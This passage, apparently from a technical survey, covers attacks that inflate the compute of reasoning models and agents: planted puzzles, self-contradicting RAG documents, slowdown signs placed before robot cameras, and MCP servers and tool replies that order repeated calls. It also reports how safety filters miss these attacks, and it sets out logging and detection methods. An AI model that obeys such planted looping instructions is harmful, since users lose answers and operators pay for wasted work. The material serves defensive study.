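Kumar and colleagues compared successive models and concluded that newer ones are more vulnerable. Under attack, GPT-5 used 3,610 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini, which was released seven months earlier. Among Anthropic's models, Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 tokens, 2.3 times as many as the 1,710 used by Claude 3.7.

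The first comparison depends on the dataset. On SQuAD, GPT-5 used 2,940 tokens under attack and o3-mini used 4,900, so the newer model did better there. The results give no sign that developers have fixed the problem, but they also do not establish that models are generally becoming more vulnerable. Kumar and colleagues also report that the price per token rose more than 16-fold between Claude 3.7 and Fable 5. That figure is probably far too high, because they appear to have compared the older model's input price with the newer one's output price.

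### Defences and their side effects

Three commercial or open detectors, Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, flagged none of the planted puzzles, which are maths exercises with no harmful content or strange strings.

Kumar and colleagues also tried two ways of cleaning the source before the model reads it. In one, GPT-4o kept only the passages relevant to the user's question. In the other, a language model reworded the whole source. These are the results on MuSR, where the target used 540 reasoning tokens and answered 60% of questions correctly without an attack:

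| Defence | Woven puzzle: tokens | Woven puzzle: correct | General puzzle: tokens | General puzzle: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | Not reported | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | 450 | 30% | 3,030 | 0% |
| Rewording | 820 | 40% | 250 | 50% |

Filtering removed the extra reasoning caused by the woven attack but also halved the number of correct answers. Against the general puzzle, filtering was worse than no defense. The model still did the extra reasoning, and its answers were entirely about the puzzle, presumably because the filter kept the planted text and removed the story. Rewording worked better, though it lowered accuracy somewhat. The sample was probably tiny, since every accuracy figure is a multiple of ten and the undefended attack seems to have raised accuracy from 60% to 100%, so the direction of the large effects is more believable than their size.

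Another option is to limit the model's reasoning effort, which OpenAI lets developers set. On o1, the attack raised reasoning from 350 to 4,940 tokens at low effort and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort. The proportional increase was slightly larger at low effort (14.3 times against 12.6), but the model used about half as many tokens under attack as it did at high effort. If software chooses the effort automatically, planted text could cause it to select a high setting. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest basing the choice on the user's question alone, though they did not test this.

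Yang and colleagues found that a defence using tools cut the tokens used on their puzzles by 90.15% on average. This is plausible because a short program can solve a Sudoku almost instantly, but the coding agents also wrote programs, and used thousands of tokens to write them. Handing a puzzle to a ready-made solver would use fewer tokens, and ignoring the puzzle would use the fewest.

### Documents that contradict themselves

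An attacker can also prolong reasoning with contradictory evidence. In *CODE* (January 2026), Zhang, Jia and colleagues planted one document per question in a RAG system. Suppose a user asks how many islands a country has. The document gives three slightly different numbers, each with a plausible reason, such as a different rule for what counts as an island. It also cites an internal note according to which exactly two of the three statements are true, while the evidence supports only one. No reading satisfies both the note and the evidence, and the model keeps trying to reconcile them.

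They tested this on 200 questions with numerical answers from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The system retrieved the planted document every time. Reasoning tokens rose by factors of 5.3 to 24.7 across five models. These are the HotpotQA results, with three of the four defences they tried:

| Model | Clean tokens | With document | Factor | Told to be concise | Told to stay within a token budget | TrustRAG filter |
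|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 24.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Zhang and colleagues counted tokens but published no timings. At 100 tokens per second, the extra tokens from Qwen-Plus would have added almost nine minutes to the user's wait.

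They also report larger factors, up to 43, by calculating a factor for each question and then averaging. This gives great weight to questions that normally need very little reasoning. If one question goes from 100 tokens to 5,000 and another from 5,000 to 10,000, the average of the two factors is 26, but total use has only about tripled. The factors in the table compare total use, which is the basis for billing.

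Accuracy rose under attack on every model, for example from 72% to 81% on GPT-5.1. One of the three numbers in each planted document was the reference answer, so the attack gave the model information that it might not otherwise have found. The rise therefore does not show that contradictions make models more careful. An attacker who did not know the right answer would probably leave accuracy lower.

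Most of the extra reasoning came from the contradiction. Rewriting the document in a style that encouraged checking, such as audit language, added less on most models. A plain request to be concise helped a lot on Qwen-Plus but only moderately on other models. *Chatter Attack* (2026), a November study of a different resource attack, likewise found that defences such as instructions to reason briefly and a change to how the software picks tokens shortened the output but didn't bring it back to normal.

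### Text in front of a robot's camera

Some robots use a model that reads camera images along with text, so it also reads signs in those images. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (July 2026) placed text in road scenes and asked three open models to say in one sentence what the vehicle should do next. The most effective texts combined a small calculation, a moral dilemma, a request for a program and a demand for an explanation before the decision.

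To find them, Han and colleagues took advantage of an early sign of trouble. Certain words in the first 32 tokens of a reply, such as "ethical" and "analysis", tended to precede a long response. This let them rank candidate texts without waiting for full replies, and the ranking correlated well with the actual delay (0.73, where 1 is a perfect match). They then tested the four best texts on 3,000 new images. They repeated the test with a camera on a small robotic vehicle, which faced an A3 sign about two metres away in an office:

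| Model | Slowdown on road images | Slowest 5% of cases: added delay | Slowdown with printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 2.3–7.0 times | At least 37 seconds | 2.0 times |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.8–3.1 times | At least 70 seconds | 2.1 times |
| Kimi-VL | 1.2–2.2 times | At least 30 seconds | 4.7 times |

The largest slowdown on road images, 6.96 times, was on Gemma3, the model used to develop the texts. The results on the other two models are a better guide to what an attacker could do to an unfamiliar robot. Each result with the printed sign is the median of three measurements in one room, so their ranking means little.

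A control with an equally long notice about community classes left response times within 4% of normal, so length alone does not explain the effect. Puzzles from OverThink, drawn onto the images, slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 2.4 to 3.8 but hardly slowed Kimi-VL or Qwen3-VL, so a puzzle that slows a model when placed in a document may not do so when placed on a sign.

The vehicle stood still, and no robot acted on the answers. The models were also slow even without the attack. In one example, a reply took 8.2 seconds normally and 47.7 seconds under attack. No vehicle could safely wait even 8 seconds to brake, so the more realistic targets are robots that use such a model for slower decisions, such as choosing a route. Han and colleagues recommend a strict time limit, after which the robot switches to a simpler model or a fixed safe action. They did not test this, but it would also protect the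 robot from a slow network.

### Long reasoning without repetition

Software can catch the loops described in the previous section because they repeat the same words. One defence in Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource consumption cuts off a model's reasoning after two consecutive repeated chunks of at least ten tokens, or five shorter ones, and prompts the model to reconsider. A planted Sudoku also produces reasoning that is useless to the person who asked the question, but that reasoning is often correct and would rarely trigger such a rule, because each step concerns a different cell or digit.

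Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, found similarly varied responses when they broke maths problems by deleting premises or swapping them between problems. The long responses were full of second thoughts and self-contradiction, and were "not merely repetitive". Their search for effective problems rewarded a mixture of length and words that signal hesitation. In one test on competition maths, the best mixture produced responses averaging 18,315 tokens, compared with 6,258 when the search rewarded length alone. The study concerns the model's habits rather than planted text, because users would have had to submit these problems themselves.

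OverThink depends on solvable puzzles, which the model can finish before returning to the user's question. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that makes the model put off its conclusion until it reaches the length limit, so the user gets no answer. The attacker changes the numerical representation of a token inside the model, which cannot be done by editing a web page.

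Counting words of hesitation might reveal a model that keeps doubting itself, but it would also flag legitimate work on a hard problem. The detectors described later try to separate reflection from looping. Neither test would show whether the reasoning serves the user. A monitor could compare the reasoning with the question and stop a model that was solving a Sudoku when the user had asked about Mars. It would have more trouble with a puzzle built into the article, where the calculation appears to be about a Mars landing.

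## Tool replies that keep an agent calling tools

In 2023, Rehberger tested whether a tool's reply could keep ChatGPT calling the same tool. Each reply contained an instruction to call the tool again. OpenAI had anticipated such a loop, and ChatGPT stopped after ten calls.

A planted puzzle lengthens a single response, whereas a recursive call like this one makes the agent produce more responses, so the attacker is no longer limited by how much a model can write in one response.

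### Why a cap on each response is not enough

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context and either calls a tool or gives its final answer. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the call, adds the reply to the context and runs the model again. In *MCPDisCo* (2026), a study of training methods for such agents, the model can look for a suitable tool, call one, or finish at each step.

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) explains that the server publishes each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and the agent's software puts these in the model's context. The tool's code stays out of the context. When the model writes a call, the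 software passes it to the server and returns the result. Anyone can run a server, so both the description and the reply may come from a stranger.

In most agents, the model also decides when the task is done. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes some harnesses that ask the model whether it has finished and others that stop when it writes a response without a tool call. In both cases, the model decides based on a context that includes the tools' replies. An outside check, such as running a program's tests, is harder to manipulate but works only when software or a person can verify the result.

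If a system allows $M$ tokens per response and the agent takes $n$ turns, it can write up to $nM$ tokens. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, ten tool calls and a final answer could come to 180,224. The input grows faster still, because the harness resends the whole history on every turn. If the context starts with $c$ tokens and each turn adds $a$ more, the model reads this many tokens over $n$ turns:

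$$nc+a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

With $c$ at 5,000 and $a$ at 10,000, the input totals 180,000 tokens over six turns and 720,000 over twelve. Doubling the number of turns quadruples the input. A cap of 16,384 tokens would not have cut off any response. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't change how it grows.

### Orders to repeat an action

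Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, measured how often a plain order to repeat the last action kept an agent from finishing its task. They ran 144 test cases with more than 300 tools. A language model played the part of the tools, since setting up that many real ones would have been expensive. These are the failure rates for three models that are now long out of date:

| Model | Failed without attack | Failed with the order to repeat |
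|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| Claude 2 | 10.5% | 88.1% |

Telling the agent to do something irrelevant was less effective, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate to only 26.4%. The agents judged their own success, with some human spot checks. The study counted failed tasks, not tokens, so it gives no amplification factor.

In these tests the order was part of the user's own message. Zhang and colleagues also built two working agents, one that handled Gmail and one that analysed data files, and tested the order both in the user's message and in the emails or files the agents read. In the user's message it worked 90% of the time on the Gmail agent and 85% on the data agent. In an incoming email it worked 20% of the time, and in a data file it never worked, even when the file contained nothing else. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites the study as evidence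 that injection causes endless loops more than 80% of the time, but on these two agents the rate was that high only when the order was in the user's message.

Unlike refusal loops, these left no trace. The agent handled ten new requests normally even with a successful attack still in its history.

### Text that makes a task seem unfinished

An agent that has found its answer has little reason to follow a planted instruction to repeat itself, so Xu and colleagues wrote text that made the task look incomplete. The ten kinds of text included false completion scores, invented rules about checking every claim, and praise for continuing. They tested each kind on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools, with eight models ranging from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro.

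The agents took 2.33 times as many steps on average. GPT-4o mini was the most affected, at 3.50 times, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.95, Gemini 3 Pro at 1.74 and GLM-5 at 1.31. Praise increased the steps most overall, by a factor of 2.71. The effect also varied by task. A fake system directive multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by 1.68 on maths, where an agent can check whether its answer is right.

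Xu and colleagues then built a program that tests how a model behaves in eight short runs and writes text to suit that behavior. This raised the average to 3.57 times as many steps, with a peak of 25 times. They report that the attack succeeded in 86.3% of cases, but they counted a case as a success if any of up to 60 attempts at least doubled the number of steps. Someone who plants a page and waits for an agent to read it gets one attempt per visit and doesn't see the result.

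The tools in this study were also simulated. Each search returned something plausible, so an agent told to keep looking could always find more to read. On the real web it would sometimes hit a dead link or a login page, which might end the search sooner or prolong it.

### A server that holds back its result

An attacker who runs a tool has more leverage than one who plants text in a page, because the agent needs the tool's output. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack that exploits this to make a task consume more tokens while still letting the agent complete it. The malicious MCP server offers the same functions as a legitimate one, but its replies report progress and instruct the agent to call again, including a long stretch of filler in every call. If the model abbreviates the filler, the server repeats the instruction. After a set number of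 calls, the server returns the real result and the agent answers the user.

Real services sometimes require several steps, so a tool reply that prompts another call is not obviously suspicious. An automated search improved the wording by making small changes and keeping those that worked.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models that they ran on their own machine with eight GPUs. They took 261 questions from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two benchmarks for tool use, choosing only tasks that needed a single tool. The agent ran in a simulator adapted from the open-source framework Qwen-Agent, and the tools returned fixed placeholder results. The output cap was 16,384 tokens per response. These are the BFCL results:

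| Model | Output tokens, honest server | Output tokens, malicious server | Amplification factor | Tasks solved, honest server | Attack worked and task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
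| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |

On ToolBench, the attack multiplied the number of tokens the models wrote by 66 to 483. The highest factor in the study was Mistral's 658, because Mistral normally needed only 87 tokens. Under attack it wrote 57,255, the fewest of any model. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, that output would cost $2.29 instead of about a third of a cent.

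The attack was set up for six tool calls, so these totals average roughly 9,500 to 15,000 tokens per call, which is below the output cap. ChatGPT's old limit of ten calls would not have stopped the attack either.

Zhou and colleagues describe task success as close to normal, which is fair for the four models that lost about six points on BFCL, but Qwen lost 16 and Llama-DeepSeek 19. The last column leaves out tasks that the agent solved without going through the long calls, so the real success rates may be somewhat higher. Most users would still have received a correct answer, but with a delay.

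The automated search improved the attack's reliability more than it increased the output's length. A hand-written version of the server already produced between 33,000 and 71,000 tokens per question, but on most models the attack and the task both succeeded in only 50 to 64% of cases.

### Memory and other users

While a model writes, the machine stores intermediate results for every token in the context to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, takes up GPU memory until the request ends. With 25 questions running at once, peak cache use was usually below 1% of capacity with the honest servers and 35 to 74% with the malicious ones. If 25 attacked agents take up 74%, about 34 would fill the cache, and further requests would have to wait.

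Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on other users by running a fixed, harmless workload on the same machine. The workload's speed fell by 35 to 66%, depending on the model and benchmark. OverThink's planted puzzles, which led to at most about 13,000 tokens per question in these tests, mostly had little effect on that speed.

A large provider spreads its customers over many machines, so a few attacked agents would slow very few of them. The test more closely resembles a company that runs one model on its own server for all its staff. Legitimate work with long contexts fills the same cache, so an operator who saw only that the cache was full could not tell an attack from heavy normal use.

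### Which defences noticed

Zhou and colleagues tried to detect the attack with a perplexity filter, setting its limit at the highest score of any ordinary tool description in the benchmarks. The attack scored far below that limit because the server's messages are plain, predictable English. The researchers also asked the model to watch its own behaviour for anything suspicious, and gave complete records of the runs to two safety filters, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama Guard 3. Each of these flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

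Safety filters look for harmful content, so they can miss a long list of filler that is expensive but otherwise harmless. *Breaking Agents* found the same gap in 2024. When asked whether an instruction was harmful, the agent's model recognised 90% of injected instructions to do direct harm but none of the instructions to loop. When Zhang and colleagues asked about deliberate malfunction instead, the model caught 20% of the looping instructions.

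The filters in Zhou and colleagues' test often flagged OverThink's puzzles, although Llama Guard flagged none of them in the original OverThink experiments. The newer test put the puzzle in the user's request and showed the filter the whole run, which may explain the difference. The difference also suggests that a detector's score in one setup is a poor guide to its score in another.

Limits on tokens per session and on tool calls capped the cost, but they triggered no alerts, and the attack tended to use up whatever they allowed. If a server requires more calls than the agent is allowed to make, it will never return its result, so the limit prevents a large bill but the task fails.

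### From the simulator to a billed account

A similar attack on a working agent was much less expensive than the simulator would suggest. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, installed a malicious skill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with commercial models and real billing. The skill used the same stalling method, at three levels of intensity. This is what happened at the highest:

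| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens, malicious skill | Output tokens, malicious skill | Cost, normal | Cost, malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 1,273 | 1.9 cents | 28.6 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 3,667 | 0.8 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5,333 | 18.7 cents | $1.01 |

The cost rose by factors of 15, 3 and 5. These factors are approximate because the attacked requests were compared with typical normal requests, not exact matches. The costs are upper limits because Dong, Lu and colleagues did not apply the discount for text the provider had already processed, which made up most of the input.

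In OpenClaw, no model wrote more than 5,333 tokens, compared with at least 57,000 in the simulator. OpenClaw gives its models a command line, and they used it to write short scripts that produced the filler. DeepSeek did this early on, and its costs hardly changed as the skill required more. The simulated tasks involved a single tool, so those models probably couldn't do this.

Here, nearly all the extra tokens came from rereading the input, whose growth Zhou and colleagues had treated as a secondary effect. OpenClaw sends its own instructions and its list of skills with every call, so even a short extra turn uses many tokens. Normal requests also use more tokens for this reason, which makes the amplification factor smaller.

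Claude's run at the highest level failed. The conversation outgrew the context window, the harness condensed it, and the agent never returned the expected result. The user would have paid about a dollar and received no answer. A study that counted only successful attacks would have left out this outcome.

Many commercial agents ask the user to approve tool calls, and Rehberger recommends against letting tools run without a person's involvement. Neither *Beyond Max Tokens* nor *Clawdrain* tested this safeguard. A user who had to approve the same lookup six times, each time with pages of filler, would probably get suspicious, but one who had told the agent to stop asking about that tool would get no warning. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP's security, also warns that reviewers tire of constant alerts and that calls spread over several servers are hard to trace.

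How much the user notices also depends on the interface. According to Dong, Lu and colleagues, a chat window may show every call with its contents, while a terminal that reports the agent's progress may show only a short message. A scheduled job can run with nobody watching. In two runs the researchers timed, the attack added 24 seconds with DeepSeek and 56 seconds with Gemini, delays that many users would blame on a slow service.

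The simulator's factor of 658 is therefore a poor forecast for a commercial agent with a command line and a long system prompt. The weakness itself carries over, since all three commercial models took the extra steps. A company whose agents have only a few narrow tools and cannot script the filler might see costs closer to the simulator's.

### Budgets and the newest models

Models released in 2026 can also keep calling tools until a limit stops them. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, November 2026) studies an attacker who is a paying customer of a business service. The customer supplies a tool that reports on a background process, and asks the agent to confirm that the process has finished before ending the task. As long as the process keeps receiving new work, the tool truthfully replies "not yet", and the agent checks again.

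On one office task, the open model Qwen3.8-27B went from 5 tool calls to 200, the most the test allowed. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 5 to 26 on the same task and stopped before reaching the limit. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Sonnet's requests rose from 29 to about 2,700 and hit the limit. Yu and colleagues chose the tasks, so these increases may not be typical.

This case shows that an agent can use up its budget even when every tool reply is accurate and the model does what it was asked, although the attacker writes the request, so it is not a case of planted text. When the background process received only ten updates and then caught up, Qwen stopped by itself after 37 calls. A person would check less and less often. A harness could enforce that by doubling the wait after each unchanged reply. An agent that started with a one-second wait would then check only about a dozen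 times in an hour.

Reviewing tools before installing them helps against some of these attacks. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a source code review rejected all the tools from two earlier attacks, including LoopTrap, but passed the tools the researchers had built.

### Loops between agents

An agent's reply can be another agent's input, so text that causes a loop can spread between agents. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an attacker who controlled one agent. The receiving agent fell into a loop 30% of the time when one Gmail agent wrote to another, and 80% of the time when a data agent passed its results to a Gmail agent. The data agent had ignored the same kind of instruction in its files, so an agent that resists an attack can still pass it to one that doesn't.

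Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for current models. *Agents of Chaos* does report that agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system got into conversational loops that consumed resources. The agents also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. The paper cites 2025 work by Cemri and colleagues that found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks.

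Whether such text spreads widely depends on how many agents each message reaches. Suppose an agent passes the text to $k$ others, and each of those passes it on with probability $p$. On average, the number of affected agents grows if $kp$ is above 1 and dies away if it is below. With $p$ at 30%, a message that goes to three agents would tend to fade out, while one that goes to four or more, as a message to an office mailing list easily could, would tend to spread.

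Two agents can run up a large bill just by messaging each other. If they exchange 1,000 messages of 200 tokens each, they write only 200,000 tokens, and no message comes near an output cap. But each reply requires the model to read the conversation so far, so the agents together read about 100 million tokens. At $8 per million, Claude Fable 5.2's input price, that would cost about $800 before any discount for repeated text. If the agents belong to different companies, each company sees only its half of the bill.

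## How to detect and measure these failures in a running system

When two agents exchange 1,000 short messages, no single request looks wrong, because each ends naturally after about 200 tokens and produces no error. A planted puzzle can be just as hard to detect, because the user still gets the right answer. In their survey of resource consumption, Zhang and colleagues point out that usage can build up across tool calls, memory updates and messages between agents while the final output looks normal. To find such failures, an operator has to record more than errors and combine the records by task and by source.

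### What to log for each request

A useful record contains the stop reason, the number of tokens of each type, the time taken, the tool calls, the outside sources the model read, and whether the assistant completed the user's task. A shared task number lets the operator add up all the requests for one task, including retries and work the agent passed to other agents.

Operators should count input, reasoning and visible output tokens separately, because a planted puzzle mostly adds reasoning, runaway text adds output, and a long series of tool calls mostly adds input. They can find repeated tool calls by logging each tool's name and a hash of its arguments and result, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. They should also log a hash of each source, because a web page may contain planted text one day and not the next. A saved copy of the source allows later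 tests, but planted text in a log could also stop an AI system that a company uses to read its logs.

Task completion is the hardest item to record. An agent's own report is unreliable because a harness that mistakes a captcha answer for the stop command may report an unfinished task as finished. Better evidence comes from outside the model, such as a meeting that appears in the calendar, a program that passes its tests, or a user who doesn't repeat the question a minute later.

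These are the signals for the main failures:

| Failure | What the log shows | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A safety filter blocks the response | A stop reason for refusal or safety | A harmful request, or an ordinary filter error |
| The model refuses in its own words | A natural ending and a short reply that declines | A harmful request |
| A planted document causes abstention | "I don't know", mostly when one source is present | The documents lack the answer |
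| Refusal loop | Every turn fails after a particular source enters the context | The user keeps asking for something harmful |
| Silent stop | A natural ending with no text, or a scheduled job with no result | A badly formatted tool result |
| Runaway output | A stop at the output cap, often with repeated text | A long report or translation |
| Planted puzzle | A normal answer with far more reasoning than similar tasks need | A hard question |
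| Tool loop | Many small calls and fast-growing input | Waiting for a slow process |
| Harness stop | A harness limit and an unfinished task | A limit that is too low |

A silent stop doesn't stand out in a log, so the operator has to look for missing results. For a scheduled job, an alarm could go off if no finished report has arrived by 8 a.m. Stop reasons alone can mislead. In Anthropic's service for hosted agents, a refused turn leaves the session idle and can have the same stop reason as a natural ending, so the developer's program also has to check a separate field with details of the stop. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Responses API* (2026), describes another kind of blank reply. The model reached its output cap after producing only reasoning, so the program had no message to show.

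A correct answer that used an abnormal number of tokens stands out only when compared with similar tasks. OverThink's puzzle added about 7,000 reasoning tokens on o1. That increase would be obvious among email summaries that normally need 300, but not among coding tasks that need anywhere from 5,000 to 50,000. Even within one kind of task, the 1% of requests that use the most tokens will include many legitimate hard questions. At 10,000 requests a day, that leaves 100 to check, so it helps to see whether several of them read the same page.

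### Three ways to identify a refusal

Providers label only some refusals. In Anthropic's service, the stop reason identifies refusals by a filter but not refusals by the model itself. The service counts a refusal as an error only when the request fails the input or copyright checks. In a batch job, it reports a filtered request as having succeeded.

Other providers use different labels. OpenAI marks a response as incomplete and gives a reason, such as the output cap or a content filter. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason* has separate values for safety, forbidden terms, prohibited content and sensitive personal information. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, has a value for a model that called too many tools in a row. An operator who uses several providers has to translate these labels into one set of categories, or a change of provider may look like a change in the refusal rate.

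Automatic retries can hide refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a feature in which another Claude model answers a refused request and the response ends normally. The refusal appears only in a marker inside the response and in a list of attempts. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send the same conversation straight to the fallback model, and those responses have no marker because no model refused. The main token count covers only the attempt that produced the answer. A planted page could therefore move many users to a different, possibly less capable model while the recorded refusal rate stayed near zero.

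Phrase matching searches replies for wording such as "I can't help with". It takes little compute and catches refusals that have no label. But it may also flag "I can't find any mistakes in this contract", which is a complete answer, and it misses refusals in unexpected words or other languages. Some replies, such as one that declines half of a request and answers the rest, are hard to classify by any method.

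A judging model can read the request and the reply and decide whether the reply answers it. In the 2024 jamming study, such verdicts matched a human's more than 90% of the time. But refusals are rare, so even a small error rate on ordinary answers distorts the total. If the true refusal rate is $r$, and the judge flags a share $s$ of real refusals and a share $f$ of ordinary answers, the measured rate is

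$$m=sr+f(1-r)$$

With $r$ at 1.5%, $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 2%, the judge reports 3.3%, more than twice the true rate, and about six in ten of the replies it flags are ordinary answers. An operator who has people check a sample of verdicts can estimate $s$ and $f$ and correct the figure:

$$r=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

If a reply repeats planted text, the judge model reads that text too, and it could stop the judge as it stopped the assistant. Missing verdicts should be recorded in their own category, just as a malware scanner's refusal to analyze a file should not count as a pass.

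Testing software can fail to distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Inspect, a model-testing framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), scores a refusal like any other output by default. If a model's score falls, the tester has to check the stop reasons to find out whether the answers got worse or the model refused more often.

### One bad document among 10,000 requests

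Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and normally refuses 1.5% of them, or about 150. Someone plants a document that reaches ten requests and makes the assistant refuse nine of them. Without the document, those ten would have produced 0.15 refusals on average, so the expected total for the day rises from 150 to 158.85, or about 1.59% of requests.

The count also varies from day to day without an attack. If refusals are independent of one another, its standard deviation is

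$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.015\times0.985}\approx12.2$$

Nine extra refusals are well within that range. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off at 187 refusals, so on an average day an attacker could block about 35 requests without triggering it.

Grouping the same log by source makes the attack obvious:

| Requests | Number | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 159 | 1.59% |
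| Read the planted document | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Did not read it | 9,990 | 150 | 1.5% |

The chance of nine or more refusals in ten ordinary requests is about 4 in 10 quadrillion.

An alarm can go off at fewer than nine refusals out of ten, but a low threshold causes false alarms because there are so many documents. If the assistant reads five documents per request, it does 50,000 readings a day, enough to read 5,000 documents ten times each. A threshold of three refusals out of ten would cause about two false alarms a day. A threshold of four would cause about one every three weeks and would still catch the planted document. Real refusals also depend on the subject. A page about poisons will get more of them than a page about gardening, so the fairest comparison is with similar pages.

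Refusals are harder to trace to one document when the system always retrieves the same documents together. If it retrieves the same five documents for ten questions and refuses nine of them, each document has a refusal rate of 90%, even though four of the documents are harmless. The operator can't identify the cause from the log, but can rerun the questions with one document removed at a time.

### The paired test

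In a paired test, the operator runs the same task with and without the planted text and changes nothing else. Each run needs a fresh context and a clean memory, or text that the agent saved in one run could affect the next. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, use "benign utility" for the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack and "utility under attack" for the share it completes with one. The difference is the service lost. (The jamming rate is a version of this that counts only questions the system could answer before.)

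The attack success rate cannot replace these measures, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. In one of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, which ran an agent using the 2024 model GPT-4o on a benchmark of conversational tasks, a filter that looked for injections reduced the attack success rate from 56% to zero. But the filter also denied the user more service than most attacks would, cutting the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 51.7% to 6.9%.

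Results can also change by chance. Suppose an operator runs 200 tasks once in each version. Of these, 120 succeed both times, 40 succeed only without the planted text, 10 succeed only with it, and 30 fail both times. It would be wrong to blame the text for all 40, because the ten that went the other way show that some tasks succeed or fail at random. The net loss is

$$\frac{40-10}{200}=15\text{ percentage points}$$

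with a 95% margin of error of about seven points.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on each question 16 times, cutting each run off at many points to see what answer the model would have given. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked. Accuracy then fell by nine points by the end of the reasoning, though picking the highest of many noisy measurements probably exaggerates that drop.

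All of this happened without an attacker, so a model that keeps reasoning after it stops being useful is not evidence of a planted puzzle. The wasted share also differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two runs of the same model on the same question, so comparing one run with the puzzle to one without it gives a poor estimate of the computation it adds. Running each version several times gives a better estimate, and a third version with harmless text of the same length shows how much of the increase comes from the longer input alone.

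Before testing planted text, the operator also needs to know how often the assistant refuses harmless requests without it. Public benchmarks give a first estimate. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 machine-written ones. Both are useful for comparing models, but their prompts are mostly short questions with no retrieved documents, and developers may have trained newer models on them. A sample of the operator's own harmless requests, checked by people, gives a more relevant baseline.

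### Injections that overwrite the task

A paired test is fair only if the planted text leaves the rest of the task intact. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that in several AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaces information the agent needs. In one task, it overwrites the items and amounts on a bill that the user wants to pay. No agent could then pay the right amount, even if it ignored the injection, yet the benchmark counts the failure as an effect of the attack.

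Some of the scoring has a similar fault. In another task, the agent must summarise an article and send the summary to someone. The check requires exactly one new message in that person's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary but also an extra message fails.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the injections and rewrote the checks to look at content. With no defence, GPT-4o then completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%. They report only the combined effect of the two repairs, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point difference came from the missing data. The full difference is large enough to change the ranking of defences that are a few points apart.

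An operator can avoid this fault by adding planted text to a page without replacing anything, and checking that a person could still complete the task from the page. A real attacker who can edit a page can also delete the facts in it, which denies the user an answer without affecting the model.

### Loop detectors and their false alarms

A loop detector works while the agent is still running. The simplest detectors count how often a phrase recurs in recent output or compare each tool call with earlier ones.

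The loop detector in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, counts repeated tool calls and repeated sentences, and has settings for a further check every few turns (Google, 2025). It also tracks whether the model is writing a code block, presumably because programs often repeat lines for good reasons, and it can be turned off for a whole session. *Module loop_guard*, the documentation of a detector modelled on Gemini CLI's, describes a two-stage response. The first time the agent makes identical calls in a row, the model gets a message suggesting that it step back. If the detector goes off again, the run stops.

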